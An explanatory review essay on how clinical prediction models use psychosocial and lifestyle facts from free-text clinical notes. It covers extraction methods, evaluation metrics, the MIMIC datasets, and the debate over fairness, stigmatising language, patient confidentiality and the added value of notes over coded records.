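# Psychosocial and Lifestyle Information from Clinical Notes in Prediction Models: Fairness and Privacy Risks

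## What clinical notes record and how models read them

Clinical notes are the free-text entries that doctors, nurses, therapists and social workers write in a patient's health record. The record also holds coded data, which includes diagnosis codes, drugs, test results and tick-box fields. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death, readmission or a suicide attempt. For most of their history they used coded data, because software handled it much better than free text. Programs can now extract facts from notes or convert whole notes into numbers, and large language models can read a patient's notes and answer a question about them in one step.

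Much of a patient's psychosocial and lifestyle information (housing, money, work, relationships, trauma, mood, drinking, diet, whether they take their medication) exists only in clinical notes. Using it may improve a model's predictions, but it may also act as a proxy for race or class, pass on a clinician's dislike of a patient, or let a stranger identify a patient whose name the hospital had removed. People who work on these models disagree about how much weight to give the benefit and each risk.

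### What a note contains

Most notes are short. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, counted every note on adult patients over six years at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, and found 104 million notes on nearly two million people. The median note had 62 words and the median physician's note had 294, but patients had a mean of 16,826 words on file.

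A hospital doctor writes the discharge summary, one of the longer documents, when the patient leaves. It starts with the complaint and the history of the present illness, then covers past illnesses, medicines, allergies, the examination, test results, the course of the stay and instructions for home. Notes from clinic visits and ward rounds usually end with the clinician's assessment of what is wrong and what to do about it. Nursing notes describe the patient's condition over a shift.

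Clinical notes customarily record social facts in the social history, usually a few lines on home, work and habits. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) sorted 1,700 of these sections from Nantes University Hospital into 13 categories: living situation, marital status, children, employment status, occupation, tobacco, alcohol, drugs, housing, education, physical activity, income, and ethnicity or country of birth. Entries can be as brief as "living alone" or "former warehouseman". Only 32,666 of the 206,973 notes with set headings that the study started from had a social history.

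Social workers record the same information more fully. In *Topic modeling on clinical social work notes*, Sun, Zack and colleagues (2024) analyzed 950,000 social-work notes from the University of California, San Francisco, with software that groups words by how often they occur together. Eleven of the resulting topics concerned social risk, including money, abuse and family support. Anyone looking for social information therefore has to search several parts of the record. *Risk Factors Associated With Nonfatal Opioid Overdose*, a study of intensive-care patients, took it from the social history in discharge summaries, the family assessment and addiction history in social workers' notes, and a section on sexual and social history in rehabilitation notes.

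Clinical notes give the clinician's account of the patient, since the clinician chooses what to ask, what to write down and how to word it. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) describes discharge summaries as selective accounts written in retrospect, which may leave out the doubts and alternative explanations of the time. Few tools use what patients write about themselves, for instance in messages to the clinic. According to *PVminer* (2026), work on extracting social facts has dealt almost exclusively with professionals' notes, which often lack the experiences and stresses that patients describe in messages.

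### Four kinds of statement

Here is an invented note on a fictitious patient in an American hospital.

1. 58-year-old man with heart failure, third admission this year, breathless for four days.
2. Says he ran out of his water tablets a week ago and could not afford more.
3. Has slept on a cousin's sofa since he lost his apartment in March.
4. Social history: lives alone in own apartment, drinks two beers a day.
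5. Ankles swollen, weight up 5 kg, tearful when asked about work.
6. Non-compliant with medication, poor historian.

Lines 2 and 3 record what the patient reported. Only line 2 includes the word "says". Clinicians often leave it out, which makes line 3 look like something the hospital has checked. Line 5 records observations of his ankles, tears and weight. Line 6 is judgement. "Non-compliant" means he does not take his medicine as told, and "poor historian" is doctors' shorthand for a patient whose account they find muddled or unreliable. In line 2, he gives a different explanation for the missed tablets, saying he had no money. Line 4 was copied forward from a note written a year ago, when it was true.

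Nothing in the layout separates these kinds of statement, and software receives the six lines as one string of characters. Copied text is the hardest kind to spot, and it is very common. Steinkamp's team counted words as duplicate if they were in a run of ten that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and 50.1% of all words were duplicates. A little over half of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier notes and the rest from other people's. In the four common note types the team tracked, the duplicate share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so the true share is probably higher, although some matches between authors will be shared templates. Social workers copied less than doctors and nurses did.

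Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a reasonable response to software that requires a new document at every visit. But copying also spreads mistakes. Line 4 could easily appear in thirty notes and line 3 in only one.

### Why social facts seldom reach the coded fields

Hospitals could record the man's lost apartment as a code, since the American diagnosis list, ICD-10-CM, includes codes for social and psychosocial circumstances (Z55 to Z65). Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, found at least one of these Z-codes in the 2022 hospital claims of 2.1% of 7,069,611 people on Medicare, the US federal insurance for older and disabled people. Akinwunmi, Galusha and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes*, found one for 1.9% of 59,867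 paediatric outpatients at Yale, in a state where 12.6% of children lived in households short of food.

Z-codes are underused partly because insurers do not pay directly for them. Staff are also unsure who may record one, although coders are allowed to rely on documentation from any member of the clinical team, including nurses and social workers. A scoping review, *Social determinants of health Z-code documentation practices in mental health settings*, lists this confusion as a barrier, along with missing procedures and the subjectivity of categories such as loneliness. Clinicians may also prefer prose, as Akinwunmi and colleagues suggest, because a sentence can include details that a code cannot, such as that a patient was sleeping on a cousin's sofa in March.

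Recent US policy has weakened the incentive further. Medicare began requiring hospitals to report how many patients they screened for social needs, then dropped both of its screening measures (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program*, 2026). A billing code that used to pay for a social-risk questionnaire has, since January 2026, covered an assessment of physical activity and nutrition instead (CMS, *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary*, 2025).

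The few codes that do exist are misleading. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, the sickest quarter of patients had Z-codes about half as often as the least sick quarter at the same hospital (1.5% against 2.8%), presumably because staff treating very ill patients focus on the illness. Patients with a Z-code therefore died less often within 30 days (4.2% against 5.1%), but slightly more often once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and other illnesses. A model trained on the raw codes could treat homelessness as lowering the risk of death.

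The Nantes software found at least one social fact in the notes of 95.8% of patients, while diagnosis codes (Z-codes) gave one for 2.8%. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of text, because being married or having a job counts as a social fact, while Z-codes mostly mark problems.

### What the model is trying to predict

A prediction model learns from past cases, each labeled with the outcome or decision that the model should predict. For the man with heart failure, a developer might choose return to hospital within 30 days. Such labels can be crude. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) counts both planned and unplanned returns, so a patient who comes back for a scheduled operation gets the same label as one who is readmitted after collapsing at home. If the label is a past decision, such as a doctor's referral to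 a social worker, the model learns which patients doctors referred, not necessarily which patients needed a referral.

Prediction models can use clinical notes as extracted fields, as numbers that represent the whole text, or as plain text from which a language model produces an answer.

### Extracting named fields

The developer lists the fields to extract, such as housing, alcohol and ability to pay for medicines, and the permitted values for each. A program then finds the passages that bear on each field and fills in a value. Older programs matched words against lists, while newer ones give the passage to a language model with instructions and a form, and reject any output that does not fit the form. The values are added to the prediction model's input as extra columns, alongside age and blood pressure. Extraction has become cheap. Schwethelm and colleagues processed 300,720 discharge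 summaries for €1,895 in fees, or about 0.6 cents each.

A good extractor would return unstable housing, two beers a day and trouble paying for medicines from the invented note. A program that searches only the social history section would find only line 4 and report that the man is settled in his own apartment. The result also depends on the written coding rules. Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models*, instructed language models to assign eight social billing codes. Their rules count temporary housing as homelessness, and a patient with the homelessness code cannot also have the code for inadequate resources, even if he cannot afford something. If the sofa counts as temporary housing, the trouble paying for medicines in line 2 would not be coded.

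Extraction also drops any information that has no field, here the cousin and the tears, and it usually drops who said what. But a reviewer can read each extracted value and check it against the note.

Extractors miss facts and sometimes invent them. Recall is the share of the true facts that the extractor finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are true. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. Khan's best model, GPT-5-mini, never reported emotional abuse wrongly, but it found only one of the four admissions that had it. Precision was therefore 1.00, recall was 0.25, and F1 was 2 × 1.00 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40. F1 was 0.97 for homelessness and 0.68 for having no family caregiver, which a reader must piece together from scattered remarks.

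The study's overall F1 of 0.89 pools all eight codes, and 97 of the 139 test admissions involved homelessness, which notes tend to name outright. The average F1 with all eight codes weighted equally is 0.67. A single annotator supplied the reference answers, so agreement between annotators is unknown. Still, Khan and colleagues found real omissions in the hospital's own coding, including a patient who was described as unemployed in his note but coded only for homelessness.

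Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, reviewed 142 studies of software that identifies social information in text and found median F1 scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Half of the studies covered housing, and five covered immigration status.

### Turning the whole note into numbers

A developer can also use every word in the note instead of choosing fields. The simplest method is to count the words. The invented note becomes a row of numbers: "apartment" 2, "beers" 1, "tearful" 1, "non-compliant" 1, and zero for thousands of words it does not contain. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, then gives each word a weight. If past patients with "non-compliant" in their notes often came back within 30 days, the word raises this man's score, whether those patients refused their tablets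 or could not pay for them. Both mentions of "apartment" count the same, so the numbers do not show that he has lost his. A reviewer can at least list the words with the largest weights and see "non-compliant" among them.

An embedding replaces the counts with a list of numbers, often several hundred, which a language model computes so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. "Slept on a cousin's sofa" and "staying with friends" get similar numbers, although a word count would miss the similarity. No single number represents housing or anything else a reviewer could name, so a reviewer can't tell by looking at the numbers which line of the note changed the score.

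Copied text is especially harmful here because a sentence clinicians paste into thirty notes counts thirty times. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* cites earlier work in which such redundancy worsened text mining and topic modelling.

### Asking a language model directly

The third possibility is to give a large language model the note, or the whole file, and ask how likely the patient is to return within 30 days. Schwethelm et al. tested a similar approach for diagnosis. The model received the history, examination, laboratory results and radiology reports together and had to name the disease. In a harder variant, with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, the model had to request each examination or test itself, and the larger models still diagnosed 82 to 88% of cases correctly. The task was easier than a doctor's because the models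 worked from findings that the treating doctors had already thought worth recording.

The model receives the full text of the invented note, so a capable one may well detect that line 3 contradicts line 4 and that line 2 undercuts line 6. It can also answer without any training on local labels, which is convenient, but its estimates have then not been fitted to the hospital's own patients. The full text must also be sent to the model, which often runs on an outside company's computers. Schwethelm and colleagues lacked the hardware to run a model in-house, so they insisted on a contract under which the provider stored nothing.

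The reviewer gets an answer in fluent prose, perhaps "high risk: unstable housing, cannot afford diuretic". This explanation is also generated text, and the word "non-compliant" may have raised the estimate without appearing in it. A counterfactual test can check this by deleting line 6, running the model again and comparing the two estimates.

| | Named fields | Word count or embedding | Language model answers directly |
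|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Housing, alcohol and cost of medicines, if the form has a place for them | Every word as a count, or the general drift as an embedding | All six lines, in order |
| Loses | The cousin, the tears, who said what | Word order and context (count); any link to a particular line (embedding) | Nothing on the way in |
| Reviewer can see | Each value, to check against the note | Word weights (count); nothing readable (embedding) | An answer and stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |

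### Scoring a prediction

F1 suits extraction, where each answer is right or wrong. Risk models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Suppose a model scores five patients as they leave hospital. The two who later return scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three who do not scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who returns with one who does not, and the model orders every pair correctly except 0.4 against 0.6. Its AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

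AUROC can be misleadingly high when the outcome is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients attempt suicide, and a model ranks 40 other patients above all 10 and the remaining 950 below them, its AUROC is 0.96. But a clinic would have to call 50 patients to reach all 10, and 40 of those 50 would not attempt suicide. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision as the clinic works down the list, is about 0.12. Random ranking would give about 0.01, so the model is useful, but much less so than an AUROC of 0.96 suggests.

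None of these scores measures whether the model works equally well across groups defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Even if an attribute is left out of the data, a model can pick it up through a proxy, meaning information correlated with it. Clinical notes contain many proxies. Suppose 45 of 100 patients are Black. Forty of the 100 have Medicaid, the US insurance for people on low incomes, and 30 of those 40 are Black. The other 60 have private insurance, and 15 of them are Black. Guessing that every Medicaid patient is Black and every privately insured patient is not would be right for 75 patients, compared with 55 for guessing that no patient is Black.

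### MIMIC and the limits of one hospital

Much of the published research on clinical notes uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers in over 30 countries use it, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (2023). It appeals to researchers because most hospitals do not share their notes, whereas anyone who obtains credentials, completes a training course and signs a data-use agreement can download MIMIC's.

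The older version, MIMIC-III, covers more than 58,000 admissions from 2001 to 2012 and includes nursing and social-work notes. For the newer MIMIC-IV, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) lists 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports, but no notes by nurses or social workers. Software replaced identifying details with underscores to meet Safe Harbor, the US rule that lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, and also removed some harmless clinical words. Schwethelm's dataset has 16 sections but no social history section, though some information on substance use remains under past medical history.

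Doctors write discharge summaries once the outcome of the stay is known, so a model that "predicts" an event during the stay from the summary may be using text that already reveals whether it happened. Schwethelm's team had to remove findings from the discharge examination for this reason.

Collections of clinical notes also differ in the patients they cover. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) reports that 71.34% of MIMIC-III's 38,161 patients were White, 7.69% Black and 2.37% Asian, and that the largest age group was 71 to 80. If one in twenty of the roughly 900 Asian patients has the outcome under study, any estimate of how often the model misses it in that group rests on about 45 people. In the San Francisco social-work notes, 26.3% of patients were Asian and 12.6% White, and the median age was 33.

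Hospitals also have their own templates, abbreviations and ways of describing people, and a model trained at one hospital can learn these conventions as if they were medical information. Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, found 24 studies that had tested clinical language software for fairness on patient data. MIMIC and its offshoots made up most of the publicly available text, and every hospital involved was in the United States.

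## Three views on using narrative text in prediction

Researchers who work with clinical notes mostly agree that the notes hold social facts missing from the coded record, but they disagree about what hospitals should do with those facts. Some want prediction models to use as much of the text as possible. Others would keep notes out of any prediction that changes what a patient receives or pays. A third group favors limited use, in which software extracts a few specified facts from the notes for a stated purpose and ignores the rest. Few people fit one view perfectly, and some people who build these tools have made good arguments against them.

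### The case for using the text

Danielle Bitterman, a physician in radiation oncology at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told Fierce Healthcare that clinicians should safely "use all the information that we have" on their patients so that they can offer support early. In *Large Language Models to Identify Social Determinants of Health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2023), her research group trained language models to find six things in the notes of cancer patients: employment, housing, transport, relationships, social support and whether the patient had a child under 18. The group chose these after interviewing social workers, resource specialists and oncologists about what affects care and is hard to find in the coded record.

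The argument by Guevara and colleagues starts from the ways treatment fails. Radiotherapy usually requires many hospital visits, and a patient who can't get there doesn't benefit from it. Guevara and colleagues also quote an estimate that social determinants account for 80 to 90% of the modifiable influences on health. The estimate comes from research on American counties, so it is weak evidence about any one patient, but their argument depends only on some patients doing badly for reasons that no diagnosis code records.

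Researchers studying suicide among US veterans make much the same argument. Mitra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans*, point to relationship breakdown, money trouble, legal problems and childhood adversity, all of which earlier studies had linked to suicidal behaviour but codes capture poorly. They also cite research in which 80% of people who died by suicide had contact with primary care in the previous year, so someone probably had a chance to record relevant information. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enriched social determinants of health improve prediction of suicide death*, want predictions to guide intensive case management for people leaving psychiatric hospitals.

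Ronaghi, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) at Stanford prefer text that comes from the patient. They object that the fixed categories in questionnaires leave out much of what patients would bring up themselves. Clinics have responded by writing their own forms, which makes it hard to compare patients across clinics. For *Structured Insight from Unstructured Data*, the team asked 65 people with type 2 diabetes, all aged 65 or over, to talk about their lives and their illness, then used a language model to sort what they said. Nearly half of the participants were Asian American or Pacific Islander, a population that diabetes research has tended to neglect.

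Others would go further. *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) argues for predicting disease from patients' whole accounts, and cites a review of 96 emergency triage models in which only about a third used any free text. In UIC's *How AI can mine patient records to pinpoint social impacts on health*, VK Gadi, a cancer physician at the University of Illinois, hopes that hospitals could "continually assess for the true social drivers of health". A patient who had told a nurse about an eviction might not want to be assessed continually.

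These researchers acknowledge several limitations. In Healio's *AI identifies most patients with social determinants of health in electronic records* (2024), Bitterman called it "striking" how far a model's reading of a sentence could change when her team added a word for race or gender. She also said that clinical studies had yet to test whether this kind of screening improves care. Guevara and colleagues note that their patients were mostly white and all treated in Boston. Mitra's group reports many false alarms, which are unavoidable when the outcome is so rare. Even among the discharges that their best model ranked as highest risk, about 99 in 100 were not followed by suicide. They warn that a false alarm can distress and stigmatise patients and damage their trust in the clinic, and they want clinicians to treat the score as an aid and make the decision themselves.

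### Why leaving the text out is not neutral

Developers who worry about bias in clinical notes may think it safer to leave them out. People who favour using the notes reply that a model without them still scores every patient, and that its mistakes mostly affect patients whose needs nobody recorded in coded data.

Suppose 1,000 patients with heart failure have identical coded records, but 200 of them are homeless. Within 30 days, 40% of the homeless patients and 15% of the other 800 will be readmitted, which makes 80 plus 120, or 200 readmissions in all. A model that uses only the codes can do no better than score everyone at 20%, half the true risk of the homeless patients. If the hospital sends a nurse to every patient who scores above 30%, nobody gets a visit. With housing in the model, the homeless patients score 40% and all of them get a visit.

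The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already uses a model called REACH-VET, which ranks veterans by suicide risk from coded data such as diagnoses and use of services. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, studied 2,842 veterans who had died by suicide and had notes from the preceding weeks. REACH-VET had placed 1,017 of them in the lower three quarters of its ranking. Veterans there tend to see VA clinicians less often, so the model has fewer codes to use, and the team found that adding text improved the ranking most for them. They suggest light forms of help for these patients, such as automated check-ins or peer support.

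Poorer patients may also have larger gaps in their records. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reviewed 17 US studies of low-income patients. In one study of children with asthma, 41% of the poorer children had missing records, compared with 24% of the better-off children, and the models made about a third more errors on the poorest quarter. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* also warns that many clinical algorithms ignore income, education, work and housing, which can sustain or widen health inequalities.

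Medicine has already had a version of this dispute over race. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* gives both sides. Without race in the data, developers find it hard to detect and correct a model's bias. With race as an input, a model may reinforce racial profiling, and doctors may mistake a gap produced by injustice for a fixed biological difference. Developers have recently become warier of using race, which *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* attributes to mounting evidence that it can introduce or worsen inequities when used as a predictor. So showing that leaving out a variable does harm does not settle whether to include it. Unlike race, though, social facts are something a hospital can act on, for example by finding a patient a lift or a cheaper drug. Yanny, writing for Stanford Medicine, describes a cardiovascular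 risk calculator that includes social determinants and excludes race.

Using the notes can also hurt some patients. Suppose that, in the example above, the notes mention lost housing for only 150 of the 200 patients. A model that reads the notes gives those 150 their correct score of 40%. It can't distinguish the other 50 from the 800 who have homes, and this combined group of 850 has 140 returns, so the 50 now score about 16.5%, down from 20% without the notes. If the hospital gives 150 nurse visits to the patients with the highest scores and draws lots among equal scores, each of the 50 goes from a 15% chance of a visit to none. They may be the patients who were too ashamed to mention losing their housing, or who had one short appointment through an interpreter. Bitterman told Healio that she suspects social facts are badly underdocumented even in notes, so there are probably real patients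 in this position. The omission argument therefore supports recording social needs properly at least as strongly as it supports reading existing notes.

### The case for keeping notes out of consequential predictions

A prediction is consequential if it changes what happens to a patient: whether she gets a bed, a drug, a place in a programme, a test or an insurance policy. Anadria and colleagues distinguish between stereotyping patients and denying them care or resources, and the case for exclusion is mainly about denial.

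One premise is that notes record opinions and that those opinions last. "The medical record is like a rap sheet, it stays with you," says Somnath Saha, a professor of medicine at Johns Hopkins University, in Undark's *The Invisible Effect Medical Notes Could Have on Care*. The comparison works well because a rap sheet, the American police record of a person's arrests, can list arrests that never led to a conviction. Similarly, a clinician who writes "non-compliant" doesn't have to prove it, and because clinicians copy so much from older notes, the label may reappear in notes by people who never asked the patient about it.

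Michael Sun, a resident physician at the University of Chicago, assumed that the words in clinical notes were true until his first year of medical school. That year, a professor told his class about a longtime patient whom she liked and had referred to a specialist. The specialist's notes called the patient "really difficult", "non-compliant" and "uninterested in their health", and the professor did not recognise the person they described. A model trained on notes learns from the specialist's description without the professor's view of the patient. Matthew Wynia, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, says that "non-compliant" suggests deliberate refusal, which is not a very common reason for missing treatment.

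The same few words can also contain both fact and opinion. Saha and his colleague Mary Catherine Beach collected remarks that had no bearing on health from the records of people with sickle cell disease. One was "girlfriend requests bus token". Beach calls such remarks "dog whistles" about class or race. But this one also records a transport need, and a program built to Guevara's scheme might well flag it for a social worker. Readers can take it as a sign that the couple can't afford the fare or as a reason to look down on them, and a model trained to predict some later decision will pick up whichever reading the decision-makers acted on.

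*Fairness as an afterthought* contains the general principle that a model is unjust if it relies on variables that sustain inequities between groups. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out much more than notes, because insurance status and past spending also sustain inequities. Supporters of exclusion therefore need a reason to single out text, and the obvious one is that nobody can list everything a long note conveys.

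The risk is also unevenly spread. In Dimambro's sample, veterans in the top tier of suicide risk had about 40 notes each from a period of less than four weeks, and those in the lowest tier had seven to nine. Clinicians have far more occasions to write something unkind about people who are mentally ill, addicted or often in hospital. This partly explains why the two camps don't answer each other's arguments. Supporters of using text tend to have in mind the hospital patients whose files are too thin for a model to identify their needs, while opponents are thinking of those whose files are thick and partly hostile.

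Doctors read the same notes. When Saha and Beach gave trainee doctors two versions of a case, those who read the disparaging one recommended less pain relief, so removing notes from a model would leave that bias in doctors' decisions. Those who favor excluding notes reply that a doctor can meet the patient and reconsider, whereas a model applies what it has learned to everyone in the hospital, including patients whose own doctor would have ignored a disparaging remark. Those who favor including notes argue that a hospital can test a model on thousands of records and correct it, which it can't easily do with a doctor.

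Saha objects to the wording of notes but does not ask hospitals to keep notes out of models. He wants software to read them so that departments and clinicians can get report cards on how often they use stigmatising language. Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Using large language models to promote health equity*, similarly propose treating notes as evidence about the people and institutions that produced them. A strict opponent of text in prediction can accept both ideas, because both use notes to examine the clinician without changing the patient's care.

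Saha also concedes that if a patient isn't taking a drug, the next doctor has to know, or she may see that the drug isn't working and prescribe too much. The same goes for a model that recommends doses. This complicates complete exclusion, because the information would have to come from another source, such as pharmacy records or a direct question to the patient.

### The argument from confidence

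A separate objection, the argument from confidence, would apply even if every note were accurate and polite. A man tells a nurse how much he drinks because she is treating him. He would probably not have told his employer, and he might have given his insurer a different answer. On this view, clinicians may use what he said to care for him, but any other use needs his agreement. Using his answer to charge him more without that agreement would violate this condition, even if the model were accurate.

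Patients who learn that their remarks are used to calculate a score may also stop making them, and clinicians then lose information they need for ordinary treatment. Bitterman accepts most of this argument. She told Fierce Healthcare that patients may not want sensitive social matters brought up, that clinicians should think about whether each patient wants AI used on their data, and that medicine will "lose a lot of trust early on" if practitioners use AI without telling people. She also pointed out that a model can "find hidden correlations that may reveal sensitive information about patients", so patients may give away things they never chose to disclose.

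Stanford's *Machine Learning Driven Accurate Lifespan Prediction from Electronic Health Records* presents a model that analyses a person's full record over time and predicts the months until death. Its list of uses begins with life-insurance underwriting, ahead of clinical planning. Whether or not such a model reads notes, this shows that records made for treatment have commercial value outside care.

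The argument is weaker when the prediction is part of care. If a hospital uses the man's drinking to decide whether a nurse should phone him after discharge, he might reasonably see that as the reason he mentioned it. Hospitals also reuse records without asking in many ways that few patients contest. The review boards for both Guevara's and Dimambro's studies allowed the research without patients' consent, which is common for work on existing records. The argument from confidence therefore supports asking, for each model, whether a patient who understood its purpose would feel that the hospital had respected the terms on which they shared the information, rather than banning every use of notes.

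One programme meets the objection by involving patients in writing the text. In "My Life, My Story", which *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* describes, veterans work with a writer on a one-page account of their lives, and the VA adds it to the record for clinicians to read. The patient knows what the account says and who it is for. A developer who wanted to use these accounts in a model that predicts suicide risk would need to ask for consent again, since the veterans agreed to share them so that their doctors could understand them better.

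### The case for a few named fields

Proponents of limited use think that a few facts in a note provide most of its benefit and the rest of the note carries most of the risk. If they are right, a hospital can extract those facts and leave the text itself out of the model. They set four conditions for doing so. Someone must state the purpose of the prediction, each field must have a name and a reason for being included, a person must be able to check each value against the note, and the patient must be able to have errors corrected.

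For example, suppose the hospital treating the breathless man with heart failure in the invented note wants to predict which patients will need help after discharge.

| Part of the note | What the model receives | Basis | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa since March | Housing: staying with a relative | Patient's report; contradicts the social history | Refer him to a housing adviser |
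| Ran out of tablets | Medicines: could not afford them | Patient's report | Find a cheaper drug or help with the cost |
| Two beers a day | Nothing until someone asks again | Copied from a year-old note | Ask him |
| "Non-compliant", "poor historian" | Nothing | Clinician's judgement | Nothing |

Several research groups already work roughly this way, although most chose it for practical reasons and have not argued against using whole notes. Pierson and colleagues want language models to turn notes into structured data on employment, housing and insurance, mainly so that researchers can measure inequalities that are now invisible. They think the field has dwelt too much on harm. Of the 33 equity papers in their sample of language-model research, 28 were about harms and five about opportunities. But they also say that the affected communities should help design such tools, and that language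 models are no panacea.

Ronaghi and colleagues come closest to a method that clinicians can check. Their model rated each patient from 1 to 5 on 15 topics, such as financial stress and family support, and had to support each rating with a short justification and verbatim quotations. A clinician who doubts a rating can therefore read what the patient said. The team checked five of the 65 interviews by hand and recommends manual checks in any clinical use.

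Named fields also let people notice when a model has learned something odd. Mitra's group reduced nine kinds of note to 12 yes-or-no factors, including social isolation, food insecurity and pain. In some of their models, unstable housing lowered the predicted risk of suicide. They suggest that homeless veterans are admitted to hospital more readily, which would make those in hospital a less desperate group, or that they receive more follow-up care, or that other risk factors already account for their risk. Whatever the reason, a hospital can see the problem and decide not to let homelessness reduce a patient's chance of getting help. This would be harder with Dimambro's word-count models, which had between 11,000 and 27,500 word variables depending on the risk tier, and harder still with an embedding.

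The weaknesses of this approach are mostly in the fields themselves, because somebody has to decide what counts as a problem. Guevara and colleagues label being single, divorced or widowed, or having a child under 18, as an adverse circumstance. This makes sense in a radiotherapy clinic, where such a patient may need someone to drive them home or mind the child. But in a model that selects patients for a transplant, the same label could count against a single mother. Ronaghi's scale for satisfaction with health services gives the top mark to someone who "fully trusts providers", so a patient with good reason to distrust doctors gets a worse score for saying so.

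Extraction can also remove the context that made a fact harmless. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025), in *From Context to Care*, give the example of a patient who uses tobacco in cultural ceremonies and whose doctor has warned her about smoking. They ask whether the note stigmatises her practice. A tobacco field would make this worse, because it would record "yes" and omit the ceremony. Haldar and colleagues also note that people disagree about which wording is stigmatising, both between and within communities. A fixed list of acceptable fields will therefore not satisfy everyone it describes.

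About 17% of the ratings in the Stanford study were missing because the subject never came up. Ronaghi's team filled them in from patients with similar answers, a standard technique that makes sense for a small research dataset. In a hospital record, the same technique would add a statement that nobody had made about a patient's finances. A corrected error can also return unnoticed if the extraction program runs again overnight and the old note still contains "lives alone in own apartment".

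People who want notes kept out also object that extraction makes sensitive facts easier to misuse. A remark about sleeping on a cousin's sofa is hard to find on the fourteenth page of a file, but once it becomes a column headed "unstable housing", every program with access to the database can sort patients by it. Extraction also makes the fact easier to check, but I see no easy way to prevent misuse through the design of the fields. Protection therefore depends mainly on limiting what the data can be used for, and someone has to enforce that limit.

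### The questions of fact between them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a broken confidence matters if the patient benefits, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

1. How much do notes improve a prediction once the model already has the coded record? The omission argument needs the improvement to be real for patients with uncoded needs. Limited use needs most of it to come from facts that someone can name in advance.
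2. Can a model work out a patient's race or class from notes after someone has removed the words that state them? If it can, deleting those words is no protection, and even a short list of fields may act as a proxy.
3. Does stigmatising wording change a model's output, and by how much? Saha and Beach's experiment was on people. A model might ignore "poor historian" or give it more weight than any doctor would.
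4. Can hospitals make notes anonymous? Developers often need to share text or send it to an outside company, and the argument from confidence has more force if a stranger could work out whose note it is.
5. Does the prediction lead to help or to a refusal? Nearly everyone who argues for using text describes an offer of help, but only one of the 17 studies in Razzano's review tested any help at all.
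6. Can an audit find the harm? Supporters of text rely on testing to keep it safe. As Anadria and colleagues point out, such tests need the very details about race and other sensitive attributes that hospitals prefer to remove before they share data.
7. What does the law already forbid or require, and who decides what a model may read? A stated purpose and a right of correction protect patients only if somebody has the power to insist on them.

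## How much notes add to coded records

Many studies have shown that clinical notes contain social facts missing from coded records. It is harder to show that these facts improve a model's predictions, though people who want models to use notes often treat the two claims as one. In most studies the gain is small, and some of it comes from sources other than the notes.

### Facts that codes miss

In 2023, Guevara and colleagues made one of the early comparisons of notes and coded records that used language models. Annotators read 800 notes on 770 radiotherapy patients in Boston and marked every sentence that touched on one of the team's six topics, about 3% of the total. The team then trained several sizes of Flan-T5, Google's open language model, on most of the notes and tested them on the rest. In the test set, 48 patients had at least one adverse circumstance in their notes, such as unemployment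 or no transport to the clinic. The best models identified 45 of them (93.8%), while the Z-codes that staff had entered over the same period identified one.

The comparison favours the notes in two ways. The annotators identified the 48 patients by reading notes, so they missed any problem that staff had coded but never written down. And a patient counted as found if the models detected any adverse circumstance. When the team scored each category separately, the average F1 was 0.71 for the models and 0.17 for the codes. Staff also fill in Z-codes less often than any other structured field. Guevara and colleagues cite work by Lybarger and colleagues, who included other structured fields and found that text was the only source for 10 to 30% of patients with tobacco use, alcohol use or homelessness. That range is probably a better guide to what a hospital would gain from using notes.

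Z-codes were rarely recorded across the US, as in Boston. Truong and colleagues, cited by Ronaghi and colleagues, found them on 1.9% of US hospital admissions in 2016 and 2017, and the Medicare figure for 2022 was only slightly higher.

Recent extraction results, including those from Nantes and Khan's team, confirm the gap, but their accuracy is mixed. Razzano describes Sato and colleagues' 2025 study of 4,548 admissions at Tufts Medical Center, in which software that searched notes identified drug use better than diagnosis codes, prescriptions or laboratory markers, but only 54% of the patients it flagged used drugs.

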